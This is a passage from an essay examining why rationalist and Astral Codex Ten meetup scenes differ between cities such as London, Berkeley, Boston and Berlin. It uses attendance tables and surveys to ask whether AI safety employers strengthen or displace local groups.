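The larger meetups are for readers of Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex), a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that is popular with rationalists. Twice a year Alexander advertises meetups around the world. *London ACX Meetup Fall 2025* (2025) describes one at Newspeak House, a college of political technology, with refreshments and an "unconference", in which the participants provide the program. By 2026 at least one reader found London's meetup well organized but "a bit busy and overwhelming", and offered in a comment on the blog to start a smaller one in South London,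 which another reader wanted to attend.

The visitor's first explanation, that Berkeley had a head start, is plausible because early groups seem to last. *On The Rationalist Megameetup* dates the first rationalist solstice to New York in 2011, and the city still has one of the largest. But this also means Berkeley was not the only place to start early.

The second explanation fits the visitor's complaint best. In December 2025 Lighthaven planned to stay open all month for people who wanted to rent a room, work or spend time with others. Weekly events are much easier to arrange in a permanent building than in whichever living room is free. Organizers can hold a big annual event without a permanent building, as Berlin's do by taking over a hostel for four days, but a yearly event doesn't replace regular invitations.

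Cultural difference is the hardest explanation to test. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists events in 11 British cities, including Leeds, Sheffield and Belfast, so British readers are evidently willing to meet. How often a group meets may matter more. One American blog reader recalled in 2019 that a local group quickly grew and felt more like a community after it went from one meeting a week to two. London's reading group meets about once a month.

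The visitor may also have overlooked a fourth explanation, that effective altruism takes up the time of Londoners who might otherwise organize rationalist events. London had the largest share of respondents of any city in the 2024 survey of effective altruists, slightly ahead of the Bay Area. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) counts 1,596 people at that year's effective altruism conference, the largest in the series so far. Many must have come from elsewhere, but a city that can host such a conference has enough people who like to organize events.

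### What can be counted

Few cities have attendance figures, and some of those figures are only registrations or organizers' expectations. The solstice column covers events posted in *Solstice Season 2025* (2025), so private ceremonies would be missing.

| City | Attendance figures | Winter solstice, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 23 registered for one blog readers' picnic | Weekend retreat in Kent |
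| Oxford | No figure | None listed |
| Boston | 140 at the 2019 blog meetup | Ceremony in Somerville |
| New York | 120 at the 2019 blog meetup; about 100 at the yearly "megameetup" | Ceremony in Manhattan |
| Washington | No figure | Ceremony in rural Maryland, shared with Baltimore |
| Berlin | 25–50 expected at a blog meetup; more than 250 announced for the Community Weekend | None listed |

The London figure comes from Newspeak House's *Astral Codex Ten London Meetup*, an event page for a picnic on the South Bank. Attendance may have been higher or lower than registration.

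The 2019 figures come from Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019). Boston and New York both drew more people than Berkeley, which had 105, but Alexander was touring American cities that autumn, and the meetups he attended had on average 6.1 times their usual turnout. If that average applied to Boston, its normal meetup would have had about 23 people. Boston's organizers used a betting market to predict attendance and were still off by a factor of two. Berkeley's rationalists also had many other events to go to, so attendance on one evening is a poor measure of the size of their community.

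Alexander came home thinking that many meetups were rather superficial. People discussed a favorite post or their job, then left. The exceptions were mostly in cities with group houses, and he heard people mourn the loss of the main house in their city. Another reader replied that group houses are hard to finance because people with money usually prefer privacy. The reader suggested that the houses work in San Francisco partly because rents are so high that even well-paid people will share. By that reasoning London should have group houses too, but private homes are hard to count.

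The spring 2026 list has no meetup in Oxford, which is striking given FHI's part in the origins of LessWrong. The nearest was in Reading. The list also has none in Cambridge, England, another city with several safety organizations. These absences show only that nobody volunteered to run a public meetup in either city that season, but they suggest that a city can have safety researchers without an organized rationalist scene.

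New York's megameetup, a weekend gathering for people from several cities, began in 2011, when visitors shared cars and slept on local members' couches. In 2013 the solstice celebration moved from a living room to a theater with professional musicians. The 2025 megameetup took place in a hostel, with the solstice celebration on the Saturday night.

In Berlin, the main event is the LessWrong Community Weekend, four days of workshops, talks and dancing that the participants mostly organize themselves. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2024* (2024) announced that the event was expanding to more than 250 people and taking over a whole hostel. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2025* and *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026* gave the same number. The weekend therefore grew after 2023, but the later numbers may only reflect how many beds the hostel has. Berlin's ordinary blog meetup is much smaller. In *LessWrong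 Rationality WaitButWhy SlateStarCodex Berlin*, its organizer expected 25 to 50 people based on past experience.

### Before and after 2023

If the safety jobs created since 2023 had transformed local groups, the number of meetups might have changed. The worldwide count of cities did most of its growing earlier:

| Year | Cities with a blog meetup |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 65 |
| 2019 | 81–111 |
| 2021 | 170 |
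| 2023 | 183 |
| 2024 | 171 |
| 2025 | More than 180 |

The first figure is from *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, which also gives attendance that year as between three and about 50. In 2019 organizers planned 111 meetups but reported back on only 81. In Medellín that year, the organizer was the only person there. The later numbers, from Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) and its successors for 2023, 2024 and 2025, count cities where a volunteer had arranged a meetup, whether or not anyone came.

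These totals also include places such as Fargo, North Dakota, where AI safety hiring is unlikely to affect local meetups. Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026) told volunteers to expect anywhere from zero to over a hundred people, with the highest attendance in large American cities, especially those with universities or technology companies. The organizers keep a list of past attendance by city, which would show changes in London or Boston much better than the number of cities does.

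Reader surveys help even less. In *2022 Survey Results*, 20 of LessWrong's respondents (10.8%) lived in Britain and 11 (5.9%) in Germany. A later, larger survey had 34 from Britain (6.2%) and 37 from Germany (6.7%). With so few people, all of them volunteers, the fall in Britain's share may only reflect who chose to answer. The published figures are by country, so they don't show how many respondents lived in London. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) covers 5,981 people, but the public data omit or group some answers to protect respondents' identities, which limits their use for studying particular places.

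*EA Survey 2024* compares cities' shares of respondents over time. London's share has stayed fairly high, the Bay Area's has been lower in recent surveys than in early ones, and Washington's has risen, perhaps because of policy work. The survey report warns that energetic local organizers can raise a city's response rate. Even if Washington has more effective altruists, the blog meetup there, which was held in the basement of a tea house in spring 2026, may not have more attendees.

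### Do safety jobs help local groups?

Safety employers could help a group by bringing people who already read LessWrong to a city, paying some of them enough to host others, and offering rooms that are empty in the evening. The clearest example is in Moscow, where a local AI safety hub called Monoid offered its space for a solstice in December 2025 and a blog meetup the following April. Monoid's solstice was about human values, on the grounds that a good AI should share them. Near London, the 2025 solstice was part of a retreat at a place in Kent called the Hogwarts School of Alignment and Rationality, so its hosts evidently saw the two interests as related. Neither example shows that attendance grew.

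There is even less evidence about funding. Most meetups cost almost nothing, and Astral Codex Ten's meetup coordinator can reimburse organizers for food and name tags, though more slowly in 2026 than the year before. No accounts show safety employers or their funders paying for ordinary meetups in London, Boston or Washington.

The groups have helped the field find people. Buck Shlegeris, now at Redwood Research, joined Alexander's 2019 tour with a few other effective altruists from the Bay Area, partly to interest readers in working for effective altruist organizations. Groups can lose members to this kind of recruitment if the jobs are in another city. Seattle's rationalists had complained of this a year earlier, after several people left for Berkeley. Yet Alexander said Seattle, like the Bay Area, had a "really great" community, so a group can apparently recover from such losses, or at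 least survive them.

### Or do work events replace them?

AI safety offices could also draw people away from rationalist social groups. Someone who has discussed alignment all day and stayed for a talk and dinner with colleagues has less reason to cross London for another discussion. If enough regulars stop coming, the group loses its hosts, and members who do other work lose their social life. LISA's calendar showed more than 120 people signed up for a conversation with William MacAskill. Some of its events may be open to outsiders, but a nurse who enjoys LessWrong is less likely to hear about them than a researcher with a desk there.

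There is no direct evidence that this has happened, and the nearest cases are ambiguous. In 2024 Berlin's Community Weekend fell on the same dates as an effective altruism conference because few conference centers were available. The organizers called it an "unkind choice" and offered a cheaper ticket for people who wanted to split their time. But this was a scheduling conflict between two social movements, and the weekend expanded that year.

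In Boston, Beal canceled the second session of a meetup on election endorsements because few people had come to the first (*Post-ACX Everywhere Welcomes, and October Events*, 2025). The format, voting on amendments to a document, may have been unpopular. Other groups in the area stayed active. Cambridge LessWrong held sessions on forecasting and the prisoner's dilemma in 2025, then a reading of *Hamlet* in February 2026. A fellowship dinner in Harvard Square could draw people away from the forecasting session, but is unlikely to draw them from the *Hamlet* reading. *2025 Boston Solstice, Dec 27* (Crossman, 2025) lists the same Somerville venue that *Secular Solstice Round Up 2024* (2024) listed for the previous year.

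Other things besides AI might also make outsiders feel unwelcome. In the 2026 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader who had never dared attend a meetup worried about seeming stupid and being poor compared with other readers. Several people were encouraging. One guessed that 95% of the blog's readers don't care about AI or effective altruism, but admitted to choosing the number arbitrarily and never having been to a meetup either.

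The only evidence so far for either mechanism is anecdotal. Comparing yearly meetup attendance in London and Boston with attendance in New York and Berlin could show whether groups near many safety employers grow or shrink differently from others. Organizers would also need to ask attendees about their jobs, since a meetup could stay the same size while safety researchers gradually replaced everyone else.
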